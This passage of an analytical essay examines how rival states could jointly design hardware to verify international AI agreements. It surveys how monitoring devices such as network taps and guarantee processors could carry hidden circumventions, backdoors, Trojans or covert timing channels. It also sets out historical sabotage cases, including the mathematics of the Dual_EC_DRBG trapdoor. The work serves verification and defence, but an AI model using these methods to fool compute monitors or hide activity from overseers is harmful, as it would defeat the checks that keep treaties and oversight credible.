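# Jointly designed and built verification hardware for international agreements

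## What verification hardware does and what each side fears from it

Verification hardware is any physical device whose readings or records serve as evidence that the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Nuclear inspectors use seals, cameras and radiation detectors for this. For agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), researchers have proposed devices that would sit in or around data centres and produce evidence of what the AI chips there have computed. In both fields, the evidence matters because a state that can't tell whether a rival is limiting its programme may refuse to limit its own, for fear of ending up at a strategic disadvantage. The AI devices are mostly still designs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reviewed six ways of checking compliance in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, three of them based on hardware, and found that many of the technologies involved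 have yet to be built or stress-tested.

Every check involves a host, whose facility or activity is inspected, and an inspector, which is either the other party or a body acting for it. AI papers usually call them the Prover and the Verifier. One state can be both. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that some agreements require states to demonstrate their own compliance while checking that of their peers. In a reciprocal treaty, each state is host at home and inspector abroad, so it has to judge the same kind of device in both roles.

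### Four devices

At a site where a state dismantles nuclear weapons, a radiation detector can help check the host's declaration that a closed container holds a warhead. From the energies and rates of the gamma rays and neutrons that reach the detector, a physicist could learn a good deal about the material inside, its quantity and its arrangement, all of which are secret. The detector therefore needs an information barrier, which is equipment that measures something secret and releases only an agreed result, such as yes or no. The inspector sees a green or red lamp, not the measured spectrum. Nuclear states have worked together on instruments of this kind.

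A network tap copies or fingerprints the data passing through a cable. The version that Baker and colleagues describe monitors traffic between servers or individual AI chips and logs a random sample of the data. It samples because the volume is so large. At 100 gigabytes per second, a complete recording would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) instead places the tap at the boundary between the data centre and the outside world, and lets only hashes through to the inspector. A hash is a short string computed from a larger body of data. In practice, nobody can find different data with the same hash or work back from the hash to the data.

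The host keeps the data. Later the inspector can pick a hash and demand the matching record, which goes into a closed facility that checks it without showing it to the inspector. If the host has misreported a fraction $p$ of its records, the probability that $k$ random challenges hit at least one misreported record is $1-(1-p)^k$. So 3,200 challenges give a 96 per cent chance of catching a host that misreports one record in a thousand, regardless of how much traffic there was.

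A guarantee processor is a proposed security chip that would be attached to an AI chip to check, and possibly enforce, claims about how the AI chip is used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing it between the AI chip and everything that chip communicates with, giving it access to all instructions and data going in either direction. The processor would produce signed statements, for instance that training a model took fewer than a given number of arithmetic operations, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. It would sign them with a private key stored in the device, so a recipient could tell a genuine statement from a forged one.

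In the enforcing version, the processor also controls whether the AI chip runs. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it could require new firmware (the low-level software built into a device) at regular intervals, for example every three months, and block the AI chip if none arrives.

A secure enclosure surrounds both chips and reveals tampering, resists it, or disables the device when it occurs. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think that an enclosure that only reveals tampering is enough to verify past use, because a host could hardly open many devices without inspectors noticing. A promise about future use requires an enclosure that responds to tampering. Petrie and colleagues describe sensors that wipe the secret keys and, optionally, permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses on it. They keep this mechanism separate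 from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

It is unclear how well such casings would hold against a state. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four devices on sale had the top rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, but an older IBM device had been broken.

### Circumventions and backdoors

A hidden function is anything deliberately built into a device without the other party's knowledge. Host and inspector worry about different ones.

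The inspector fears a circumvention, a hidden function that lets the host break the rules while the device reports compliance. A tap might skip every packet that carries a certain mark. A guarantee processor might sign anything the host sends it once it receives a secret sequence of instructions.

The host fears a backdoor, a hidden function that lets whoever inserted it access or control a device for spying or sabotage. A spy would seek model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), code or training data. Sabotage matters most where a device can control the host's machines. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the example of a guarantee processor that lets an AI chip run only under a valid licence. If one bloc supplied that processor to another, a planted flaw in the licence mechanism could let the supplier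 restrict the other bloc's chips in unexpected ways.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya, assumes that each party is a government colluding with all its domestic companies and that each has the most advanced offensive cyber capabilities in the world. This is a harsh assumption, and some firms might not collude, but the usual reasons for trusting a chip presuppose that its vendor is independent of the government that wants to cheat. Baker and colleagues don't assume that independence either, and several of the security experts they interviewed said that the resulting scenarios differ from the ones they normally work on.

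The two fears lead to two examinations. In authentication, the inspector seeks confidence that the device measures and reports truthfully. In certification, the host seeks confidence that the device is safe to use and does not leak secrets. The same device must pass both, and features that make one easier to pass often make the other harder. For example, an inspector could easily authenticate a tap that sent it a full copy of all traffic, by comparing the copy with the host's declarations, but no host would certify that tap. A host would readily certify a sealed tap that it had built alone, but the inspector would have no reason to believe the tap's hashes.

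Petrie and Aarne list both demands as separate design goals. One rules out backdoors for surveillance or control, and the other rules out intentional security flaws that would let insiders get around the guarantees. Cankaya and colleagues set similar requirements for their tap. The host must not be able to hide significant amounts of information in the monitored traffic, and the inspector must not be able to extract the host's proprietary information through the device.

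A component that varies the tiny gaps between the packets it sends can hide information in the pattern of those gaps. Which side this threatens depends on the line. On the line that leaves the data centre, the host could use it to smuggle out the results of undeclared work. On the line that carries hashes to the inspector, a malicious tap could use it to pass on the host's secrets.

### Deliberate and accidental flaws

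Engineers also make mistakes, which differ from hidden functions in being unintentional, however much damage they do. But a finished device doesn't show whether a flaw was intentional. For example, a tap's firmware might fail to check the length of one rarely used field, allowing a specially crafted packet to overwrite the tap's memory. The programmer may have forgotten the check, or an intelligence service may have asked the programmer to leave it out. The firmware is identical in both cases, so a code review can find the gap but not the reason for it.

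Accidental flaws in security hardware are common, which makes deliberate ones easier to hide. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and for establishing a trusted starting point in hardware. They also note that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a security component with a high certification. When flaws are this common, finding one in a verification device is weak evidence of bad faith. A competent saboteur would therefore choose a flaw that resembles an ordinary engineering mistake.

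A design can remain under suspicion for a long time. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the National Security Agency deliberately planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Dual_EC_DRBG is a random-number generator with published constants. Whoever chose those constants could have kept a matching secret that makes the output predictable, and the constants look the same whether or not they did.

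Intent is easier to infer when a chip departs from its agreed design. A hardware Trojan is a hidden function created by changing a chip's circuit during design or manufacture. If someone adds one after the parties have agreed on the design, delayering (removing the chip's layers one by one and comparing an image of each with the design) can in principle expose it. A working circuit that waits for a trigger seldom gets onto a chip by mistake. Delayering cannot expose a weakness in the agreed design itself, because the chip would match the design. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) points out that buyers of ordinary commercial chips have no trusted reference to compare with, since they receive the chip as a black box.

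Whether a fault is an accident or an attempt to cheat matters a great deal to the treaty, even though the repair may be the same. Cankaya points out that a failed hash match doesn't show whether the host tried to cheat, a cosmic ray flipped a bit, or the checking software misjudged an odd case. Deterrence weakens if a cheater can pass every anomaly off as a malfunction, but an inspector who treats every malfunction as a violation will raise so many false alarms that the agreement collapses. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for its typical false alarms beforehand and to agree on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice. The draft leaves the choice of steps as an open question for its readers.

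Once somebody has found an accidental flaw, it is no safer than a planted one. Either side can exploit it, and manufacturers typically cannot repair a fault in a chip's circuit after production.

### Where a hidden function can enter

A chip passes through several organizations before it is finished, and the risks differ by stage. In the usual route described by HiPEAC, a European network of computing researchers, the owner of a design may give its logical description to an outside design house, which turns it into a layout. The layout then goes to a foundry, a factory that makes the masks (the plates that carry the circuit pattern) and then the chips. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the American standards agency NIST, places hardware Trojans mainly in early design and manufacturing. Side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from signals such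 as power draw or timing, are more of a risk when the chip is in use.

Suppose the inspector's state supplies a network tap, built around a custom chip, for a data centre in the host's country. A plausible division of control looks like this.

| Stage | What could enter | Who controls the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A rule with a weakness known only to its author, such as predictable random numbers | The inspector's government and its engineers |
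| Logic design | Extra logic that wakes when a particular packet arrives | A design house in the inspector's country |
| Bought-in circuit blocks | Unwanted logic inside a licensed network port | The block's vendor, possibly in a third country |
| Design software | A tool that alters the circuit while producing the layout | The software vendor |
| Masks | A changed pattern on one plate | The foundry or its mask supplier |
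| Fabrication | Altered impurities in a few transistors, with the visible pattern unchanged | The foundry |
| Packaging | A different chip inside the expected case | An assembly and test firm |
| Firmware and keys | A second program, or a retained copy of a secret key | The tap's manufacturer |
| Shipping | A look-alike in place of the real device | The inspector's carrier, then the host's customs |
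| Installation | A cable that bypasses the tap, or an added transmitter | The host's technicians, with inspectors present |

The supplying state may not control every stage of production, since licensed blocks, design software and fabrication may all come from firms abroad. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) makes the same point about AI chips and names Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel among the many companies that could introduce vulnerabilities. Moving production home only partly reduces this risk. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* includes a warning that foreign agents could also pressure people inside a domestic foundry, and a complaint that sellers of licensed blocks disclose little about their security.

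*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks from chip design through manufacturing and concludes that no single countermeasure gives sufficient protection. Drawing on that survey, Cankaya and colleagues single out malicious licensed circuit blocks, Trojans made by altering a transistor's impurities, and the substitution of a whole chip inside its package. They add that nobody can patch any of these once the device is in service.

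Flaws in firmware seem easier to correct, because the manufacturer can replace most of it. However, a hardware designer normally holds the authority to sign updates, so a tap that was clean when installed can receive a validly signed backdoor a year later. Baker and colleagues conclude that the parties would need a secure way to revoke the signing keys. They also point out that firmware helps report on itself when a device starts up, so malicious firmware might report that all is well. To rule this out, an examiner may have to delayer and scan the memory that holds the first code to run.

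If the host's state supplies the tap instead, both the names in the right-hand column and the fear change. The host controls the specification, logic, firmware keys and building, along with whatever its own firms make. The inspector has to look for circumvention at every stage, including those it would otherwise leave to its own suppliers.

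## The argument that neither side's hardware will do

Whichever state supplies a verification device, the other has reason to search it for hidden functions. The case for joint design and manufacture starts from that stand-off and has four premises:

1. States have put hidden functions into equipment that others relied on.
2. An important agreement gives them reason to do so again.
3. Inspecting a finished device that one side designed and made cannot reliably rule such functions out.
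4. Both sides must trust the same device, so neither can simply use its own.

If all four premises hold, a device that one side makes alone will never satisfy the other, so both must help design and manufacture it. Aarne and Petrie come close to this position when they expect that sufficiently suspicious states may insist on an entirely new design. The historical record supports the argument well, though it covers backdoors better than circumventions. The last premise is the weakest because it is true of only some devices, depending mostly on who runs them.

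### Crypto AG and the neutral supplier

Crypto AG was a Swiss firm that sold cipher machines to the governments of more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. In February 2020 the *Washington Post*, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF reported that the American CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had secretly bought the firm in 1970. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

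A message enciphered on one machine came out correctly on another, but the cipher itself was weak. America's National Security Agency (NSA) had helped design the machines, and its codebreakers could read an intercepted message far faster than a sound cipher would have allowed. A customer who opened the case would have found an ordinary cipher machine, with no hidden transmitter.

The ownership is well documented. The reporters worked from an internal CIA history and a BND oral history, and American and German officials did not dispute that the papers were genuine. In November 2020 an oversight body of the Swiss parliament reported that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 about the foreign owners and the weakened machines. The technical details are less certain because the journalists published only excerpts, so outsiders still have to infer which models reached which countries and how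 weak each one was.

An obvious alternative to joint design is to buy the device from a firm in a neutral country, as Crypto AG's customers did. They could not tell from the firm's nationality who owned it, and the neutral state's intelligence service kept the secret once it knew. Two rival states could do better by examining a neutral firm's ownership, designs and factory. But then both would be supervising the manufacture, which is much of what joint design and construction would involve.

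The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG, so the strongest rivals of the United States were not fooled. Similar distrust would be a bigger problem for a treaty. A state that distrusts a cipher machine can build another one, but if it refuses the only verification device on offer, the agreement is left without verification.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and its unexplained constants

Dual_EC_DRBG, the random-number generator mentioned earlier as suspect, became an American standard in 2006. Software uses such generators to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict a generator's output can often work out the keys.

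The generator relies on two published points, $P$ and $Q$, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but finding the multiplier from the result is infeasible for a well-chosen curve. The generator keeps a secret number $s$, its state. At each step it computes a new state $s' = x(sP)$, where $x$ is the point's horizontal coordinate, and then outputs $x(s'Q)$ with the top 16 bits removed.

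Now suppose that somebody knows a number $e$ for which $P = eQ$. Having seen one block of output, this person tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits and recovers a short list of candidates for the point $s'Q$. Multiplying the right candidate by $e$ gives

$$e(s'Q) = s'(eQ) = s'P,$$

and the horizontal coordinate of $s'P$ is the generator's next state. A little more output shows which candidate was right. From then on, everything the generator produces is predictable. Someone who has only $P$ and $Q$ would need about $2^{128}$ steps to find $e$, but whoever chose the points could have started from $e$ and derived one point from the other.

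Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, pointed this out in 2007 and said they were not accusing anyone of doing it on purpose. In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. It described internal memos that appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered this flaw. NIST, which had issued the standard, advised that month against using the generator and later withdrew it. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million under a contract that made the generator the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything.

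The mathematics of the trapdoor is public, and so is the NSA's role in promoting the generator. The claim that the NSA kept $e$ and used it is an inference, though a strong one. Nobody has published the number or shown a message that the agency read with it. An inspector who had studied every line of the standard in 2006 would have been no better able to prove that claim.

A state that plants a weakness can't count on being the only one to exploit it. Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, used the generator in some of its firewalls with its own value of $Q$. In December 2015 the company disclosed that it had found unauthorised code in the firewalls' software. Outside researchers worked out that somebody had replaced Juniper's $Q$ in 2012, which would have let whoever chose the new value decrypt traffic.

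Both cases involve eavesdropping, so they support the host's fear of backdoors more directly than the inspector's fear of circumvention. The best-known circumvention of a compliance test was by a company, Volkswagen, whose diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and cut their emissions while the tests ran, as American regulators announced in 2015. This shows that the technique works on a large scale, but the argument that states would use it rests more on motive than on precedent.

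### Whether an agreement makes tampering worthwhile

The AI literature mostly takes the motive to cheat for granted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that attempts to subvert verification come from well-resourced states, since some parties may see a strategic benefit in cheating. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, similarly expect the potential power of large AI models to give some actors a strong incentive to evade checks built into hardware.

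However, a more important agreement also gives a cheat more to lose. Let $B$ be what a hidden function is worth to a state if nobody finds it, $L$ the loss if somebody does, and $q$ the probability of discovery. Planting it pays when

$$(1-q)B > qL, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q < \frac{B}{B+L}.$$

If the loss from exposure is nine times the function's value, a one-in-ten chance of discovery is enough to remove the incentive. An important agreement raises $B$, because the other side's secrets and one's own freedom to cheat become more valuable. It also raises $L$, because exposure might end the agreement. The agreement's importance alone therefore doesn't determine whether the incentive exists, and much depends on $q$.

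Part of $q$ is the chance that an insider talks. One interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally learn of a change to the masks of an existing chip, because software enforces the approvals and several layers of staff sign off. A weakness written into the original specification needs fewer accomplices, since everyone who later works on the flawed design can do so honestly. Most of Crypto AG's employees, for example, didn't know who owned the firm. The other part of $q$ is the chance that an examiner finds the function in the device.

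### What an examiner can miss

The easiest check is to run the device and watch its behaviour, but this doesn't reveal a hidden function that stays inactive until it receives a trigger. If the trigger is one particular 128-bit number, a tester checking a billion numbers a second would need about $10^{22}$ years to try them all. Testers can also look for the hidden circuit by taking chips apart and imaging them, but this destroys those chips and, as noted earlier, can't expose a weakness in the agreed design.

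Hardware security research often assumes an honest designer and a dishonest factory. Baker and colleagues point out that a dishonest designer doubles the work, because the examiner must establish both that the chip matches its claimed design and that the design contains no backdoor. They add that the designer could also use a subtler trick and give false performance figures. Suppose a host's chips are 25 per cent faster than the designer says. Declared work that appears to fill all the chips' time would then take only 80 per cent of it, leaving a fifth of the capacity free for undeclared work. The inspector could look for this by comparing the chips with known ones, or by scanning the circuits to count how many operations they can do per clock cycle.

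Aarne and Petrie think that firmware, software and the logical design of a guarantee processor may be particularly suited to checking after the fact, partly because of formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. They also think that a detailed international review, in which the designers have to justify each choice, could probably settle most worries about subtle flaws in an existing design. If so, a state might accept a processor it had no part in designing, provided it could question the designers.

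I expect that to fail for some weaknesses, though. For example, a proof that a device implements the random-number standard Dual_EC_DRBG exactly would also prove that the standard's trapdoor works.

Physical defences are even harder, because the science of tamper-resistant casings is less developed than cryptography. Aarne and Petrie expect that the parties may need to collaborate closely on a new design for the secure enclosure in particular.

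### The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chips

A recent dispute over the H20, an AI chip, shows what happens when a state suspects a finished product and has only the maker's word to rely on. The American company Nvidia developed the chip to comply with US limits on exports to China. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and relented in July. About two weeks later, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia and demanded the relevant documents and an explanation of "backdoor safety risks" in the chips (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*).

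The regulator's statement, which TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) quotes at length, gave two grounds. American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The statement did not identify a suspicious circuit or report a test.

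The suspicion had a basis in American policy, even if it had none in the chip itself. In May 2025 two members of the House of Representatives had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require high-end chips to have security mechanisms that detect smuggling. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) adds that the White House's AI Action Plan, published in July, recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips. On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips and activate them with special signals.

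Nvidia immediately denied the charge, telling reporters that its chips gave nobody a remote way to access or control them. It then published a longer denial, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which also opposed any law requiring such functions. The company argued that a built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. It cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an NSA encryption chip that openly gave the government a means of access, and in which researchers soon found serious flaws. By that reasoning, a guarantee processor that stops an AI chip when its licence expires would be objectionable even if both governments had agreed to it.

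Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of firms by 12 August. The notices discouraged use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work.

Trade in other Nvidia chips continued. In early 2026 President Trump permitted sales of the more powerful H200 to China. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* reports, citing Reuters, that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had received approval to buy more than 400,000 of them. IBTimes UK's *Nvidia's China Problem Deepens as Blacklisted, PLA-Linked University Acquires H200 Chips* reports that a Chinese university with military ties bought two H200s in autumn 2026. The university's cybersecurity school had already awarded contracts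 in January for access to servers containing H200s.

None of this establishes whether the H20 had a backdoor. The later purchases don't settle the question either, since they involved a different chip and a buyer may accept a risk to get the computing power. The dispute does show that a supplier's denial carries little weight when its government is openly considering the functions at issue. China also had an option that a treaty would remove. The Ministry of State Security suggested domestic chips for the most confidential posts, which makes sense for ordinary security. In a verification agreement, however, switching to the host's own chips would reassure the host but give the inspector a reason to distrust the hardware.

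### When designer, manufacturer, cloud provider and user collude

Companies can usually rely on a chip vendor to be independent of the party they distrust. For example, a bank that rents AI chips from a cloud provider may worry that the provider's staff will look at its data, so it uses confidential computing, in which the chip isolates the bank's program and signs a statement of what ran. The bank trusts the statement because the chip's designer would gain nothing by helping the cloud provider cheat.

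Baker and colleagues consider a case in which the hardware designer, manufacturer, cloud provider and user may all be working together against the inspector under their government's coordination. A signed statement from the chip is then only the host's own claim. The chip's internal counters of how much work it has done are no more trustworthy, so the inspector might want a separate power meter. The program is also suspect because the inspector, unlike the bank, did not write it and has to examine code from the party that may be cheating.

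Companies have little commercial reason to prepare for this. Most of their customers have already decided to trust the vendor, and Aarne and Petrie note that buyers are poorly equipped to judge a chip's security while competition rewards early release. Academics told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely ask leading security laboratories to attack their products. Under a treaty, however, an inspector may be able to demand on-site inspections, which a cloud customer could hardly do.

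How well the assumption fits depends on whose chips the data centre uses. O'Gara and colleagues describe a supply chain concentrated in a few companies, mostly in countries allied with the United States. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre would therefore face a designer, operator and user all under American jurisdiction. An American inspector in a Chinese data centre with Nvidia chips would have less to fear from the designer, while China would have more. If China moved to domestic chips, the American inspector would also face a designer, operator and user all under the other side's jurisdiction.

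### Who owns the device and who runs it

Even against such a coalition, the two sides don't always need a device they both trust. Baker and colleagues find that the most demanding security measures matter most for hardware that the host operates and that comes from suppliers the inspector distrusts. When the inspector owns and operates the hardware, it can buy from its own suppliers and run the same computation on machines from several of them, so that a backdoor in one would show up as a mismatch in the results.

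The main example is a small computing cluster that re-runs samples of the host's declared work. The inspector provides, guards and operates the machines. The host controls what leaves the room. It can block radio signals with a metal shield, watch the operators, search them on the way out and limit the outgoing result to a few bits. Each side can rely on its own equipment, because the inspector needs to trust the computers and the host needs to trust the room. A backdoor in the inspector's computers would be of little use for spying if it could not send anything out. Bribery could still defeat the arrangement, but a host already runs that risk in its own data centres.

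The cluster's weakness is that the inspector may need the same kind of AI chip to repeat the host's work exactly, which can bring a chip from the host's designer into the inspector's room. Baker and colleagues suggest having the host convert its code to run on the inspector's hardware, or checking the results against a model of how the chip should perform. The inspector could also emulate the chip in software, but one interviewee put the overhead at around 10,000 times, which limits that method to very small samples.

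Their distinction mainly addresses the inspector's side of the problem. If the inspector supplies a guarantee processor and the host runs it, the inspector no longer has to worry about the designer, but the host now has a foreign processor attached to its AI chips. The host can't put that processor in a sealed room, because it has to handle live traffic and may be able to stop the AI chips. Limiting the processor's output protects secrets but doesn't prevent it from sabotaging the machines around it.

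The argument is therefore strongest for guarantee processors, their enclosures, and security features inside the AI chips themselves. The host keeps this hardware, the inspector relies on its output, and some of it can interfere with the host's work. Even there, one conceivable alternative to joint design is for each bloc to supply its own processor and for the device to require the two to agree. A warhead detector with an information barrier is also a hard case, since the inspector can rely only on its result.

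The argument fails for the inspector's own computing cluster, as long as the host controls the room. It applies partly to power meters and network taps. A simple meter that stores its readings on site gives a saboteur few opportunities, and a tap requires less trust if it cannot alter the traffic and the host can check everything it sends. A tap that holds secret keys, or that analyses the traffic itself and outputs only a verdict, raises nearly the same difficulties as a guarantee processor.

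## Designing a device together

According to Aarne and Petrie, rival states have two main ways to get a design for a guarantee processor and an enclosure that they can both trust. An international group can review an existing design and change what it doesn't like, or the states can design the device together from the start. (A third way, in which each bloc builds its own copy of a component to check the other's, needs less cooperation.) Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to begin with an interim standard built from existing technology that is merely better than nothing, so states may well rely on a reviewed design while they work on a joint one.

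### Reviewing an existing design or starting afresh

Reviewing an existing design looks cheaper and faster, since many chips already contain security modules. But a manufacturer may have built its security functions so deeply into its own processors that other firms can't copy them separately. Commercial designers also tend to plan for weaker attackers than a hostile state. Open-source designs from non-profit projects avoid many of these problems, because anyone can read them, copy them and pay to improve them.

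Reviewers also see a design only after it is finished, when the designers have had years to choose both the design and the reasons they give for it. In a joint project, the other side's engineers are present while alternatives are still open, and they can insist on a different design.

Aarne and Petrie make the same argument for both routes. If engineers have to justify each choice in detail, any choice they can't defend over its alternatives, given the device's purpose, will appear to have an ulterior motive. A joint group could settle on choices that worry no major participant. This is plausible, but they present it as an argument, not as something that has worked before. Cryptographic standards are a good test, because governments have been proposing, questioning and probably sabotaging them since the 1970s.

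### From threat model to frozen design

Suppose two states want to design a network tap together. The work could go through seven steps.

1. They agree on a threat model, which sets out who might attack the device, with what skill and equipment, and what would count as success. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert attackers, whom the risk of discovery deters, from overt ones, who don't mind being seen and against whom the casing has to disable the chip. A state could weaken the device at this stage just by arguing that some attack is too far-fetched to include.

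2. They cut the device's functions to a minimum. A tap that only hashes packets needs far less circuitry than one that interprets them, and nobody has to justify a function that isn't there. Guarantee processors are harder to keep small. Petrie and Aarne think that one could be much easier to audit than a whole AI accelerator, being smaller, simpler and less dependent on speed. But they would also like it to run general-purpose programs, accept updates, and recheck the work of one of the 192 main processing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip. That takes about half a per cent of Blackwell's computing power, which is still a lot of circuitry to audit.

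3. The engineers write down a reason for every choice that affects security, along with the alternatives they rejected. For the tap's hash function, the entry would explain why they chose this function, why its output has this length, and what was wrong with the main competitors. Engineers from the other state either sign the entry or object.

4. A second team, which took no part in the design, re-derives everything that it can recompute from the record, including constants and lookup tables.

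5. The states publish the design. Petrie and colleagues want guarantee processors to be fully open source. Baker and colleagues see a drawback, which is that a host could study the published details for ways to fool the device, and they suggest that it might be best to keep some details confidential. In a joint design, however, the host's own engineers already know every detail. Secrecy would protect the tap only from outsiders.

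6. The states pay people to attack prototypes. Baker and colleagues place this step between the pilot programmes and manufacture, and suggest an international competition or testing by intelligence agencies. An agency that finds a flaw may prefer to save it for later. Rewards for independent researchers make that riskier, since one of them may find and report the same flaw.

7. Both states sign a hash of the complete design files, which include the logic, the physical layout, the firmware and the exact versions of the design software. This is the frozen reference design with which they will compare finished devices. Any later change, even a repair, reopens the earlier steps for the part it affects.

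### DES and the reasons IBM withheld

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) became an American standard in 1977. IBM designed it with technical advice from the NSA. The whole algorithm was public, but the reasons for its design were not. Many people suspected that somebody had created a trapdoor through the choice of entries in its eight S-boxes, which are tables that replace six bits with four.

Seventeen years later, Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, disclosed the criteria for the tables, which he had helped to design. The IBM team had known since 1974 of an attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has a target machine encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and predicts how the difference will probably pass through the cipher's 16 rounds. If the ciphertexts differ as predicted, the attacker can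 infer parts of the key.

IBM chose the tables to make such predictions unreliable. One rule was that for any given difference between two inputs, at most 8 of the 32 possible input pairs may produce the same output difference. The attacker's prediction for a table is therefore right at most a quarter of the time. If the difference passes through $n$ tables, and the tables are treated as independent, the whole prediction holds with probability at most $(1/4)^n$. Other rules were meant to force the difference through at least 1.6 tables per round on average. Over the 12 rounds that an attacker has to predict, the difference would then pass through at least 19 tables, so the probability would be below one in 270 billion.

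After talks with the NSA, the team kept the attack and the design criteria secret, because publishing the criteria would have revealed the attack and lost the United States an advantage over other countries. Coppersmith was defending his own work, but his account has independent support. Biham and Shamir rediscovered the attack and published it in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*. Their method could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. It was faster than trying every key on versions with up to 15 rounds, but not on the full 16-round cipher.

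The unexplained choice did have an ulterior motive, which was to hide a strength. The same could happen in a joint project. If a state knows of an attack that its partner does not, it can either propose a defence without explaining it, which will look like a trapdoor, or explain the defence and reveal the attack.

The vindication was only partial, because the key was short. The encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard* reports that the NSA tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they compromised on 56. Anyone could see this weakness, and critics complained about it at the time. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days by trying possible keys until one worked.

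### The open competition for AES

NIST replaced DES through a public contest that began in 1997. It accepted fifteen designs from around the world, and the competing teams and other cryptographers spent about two years attacking them in public. In 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Rijndael uses a single S-box generated by a short formula instead of DES's tables of unexplained numbers. Daemen and Rijmen offered to let anyone who still suspected a trapdoor replace the S-box with another. Nobody has since publicly shown a practical attack on the full cipher.

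This is the best evidence for open justification, though it supports competition more than collaboration. The losing teams had a strong incentive to look for faults in the winning design, whereas engineers who have spent three years on a joint design may be reluctant to find faults in it. Openness also didn't persuade every government, as China and Russia kept their own national cipher standards.

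### Simon and Speck at ISO

In 2013 the NSA published two ciphers for very small devices, Simon and Speck, without explaining why it considered them secure. The United States then tried to have them included in an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard. In the first consultation, the American and Russian standards bodies supported their inclusion, while the German and Norwegian ones objected.

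The main dispute was about the number of rounds. More rounds make a cipher slower but safer. A cipher's security margin is the share of its rounds that the best attack cannot reach. In 2017, after years of resistance from national experts, the NSA released a design rationale in which it claimed that the margins averaged around 30 per cent and never fell below 25. Using figures from the same document, the experts calculated margins of between 12.5 and 27.8 per cent for every version of Simon except the smallest, and at most 18.2 per cent for Speck. The designers then halved one of the estimates used in the Simon calculation, explaining that the original had been very conservative. ISO rejected both ciphers in April 2018.

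Most public information about these meetings comes from people who opposed the ciphers. The NSA maintained that its analysts had studied both for years and found them sound, and nobody has publicly shown a trapdoor in either. ISO's rejection was also only partial. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* reports that in November 2018 ISO published standards for using both in radio-frequency identification tags, and ISO/IEC confirmed the Simon standard in April 2024.

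Demanding reasons from the NSA helped the objectors even though they never proved a bad motive. They could compare the NSA's claims with its own numbers, which gave other countries grounds to vote no. Two states designing a device together have no such vote. If one refuses to explain a choice, the other can only accept the choice or hold up the whole project.

### Good reasons for a bad design

DES and Simon show what may happen when designers withhold their reasons. But a saboteur may have good reasons to give, which is a more serious problem for the justification argument. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015) studied this problem in *How to manipulate curve standards* for elliptic curves, which underlie Dual_EC_DRBG and much other cryptography. They imagined a standards author who secretly knows of a weakness that affects a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the curves that everybody else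 believes to be secure.

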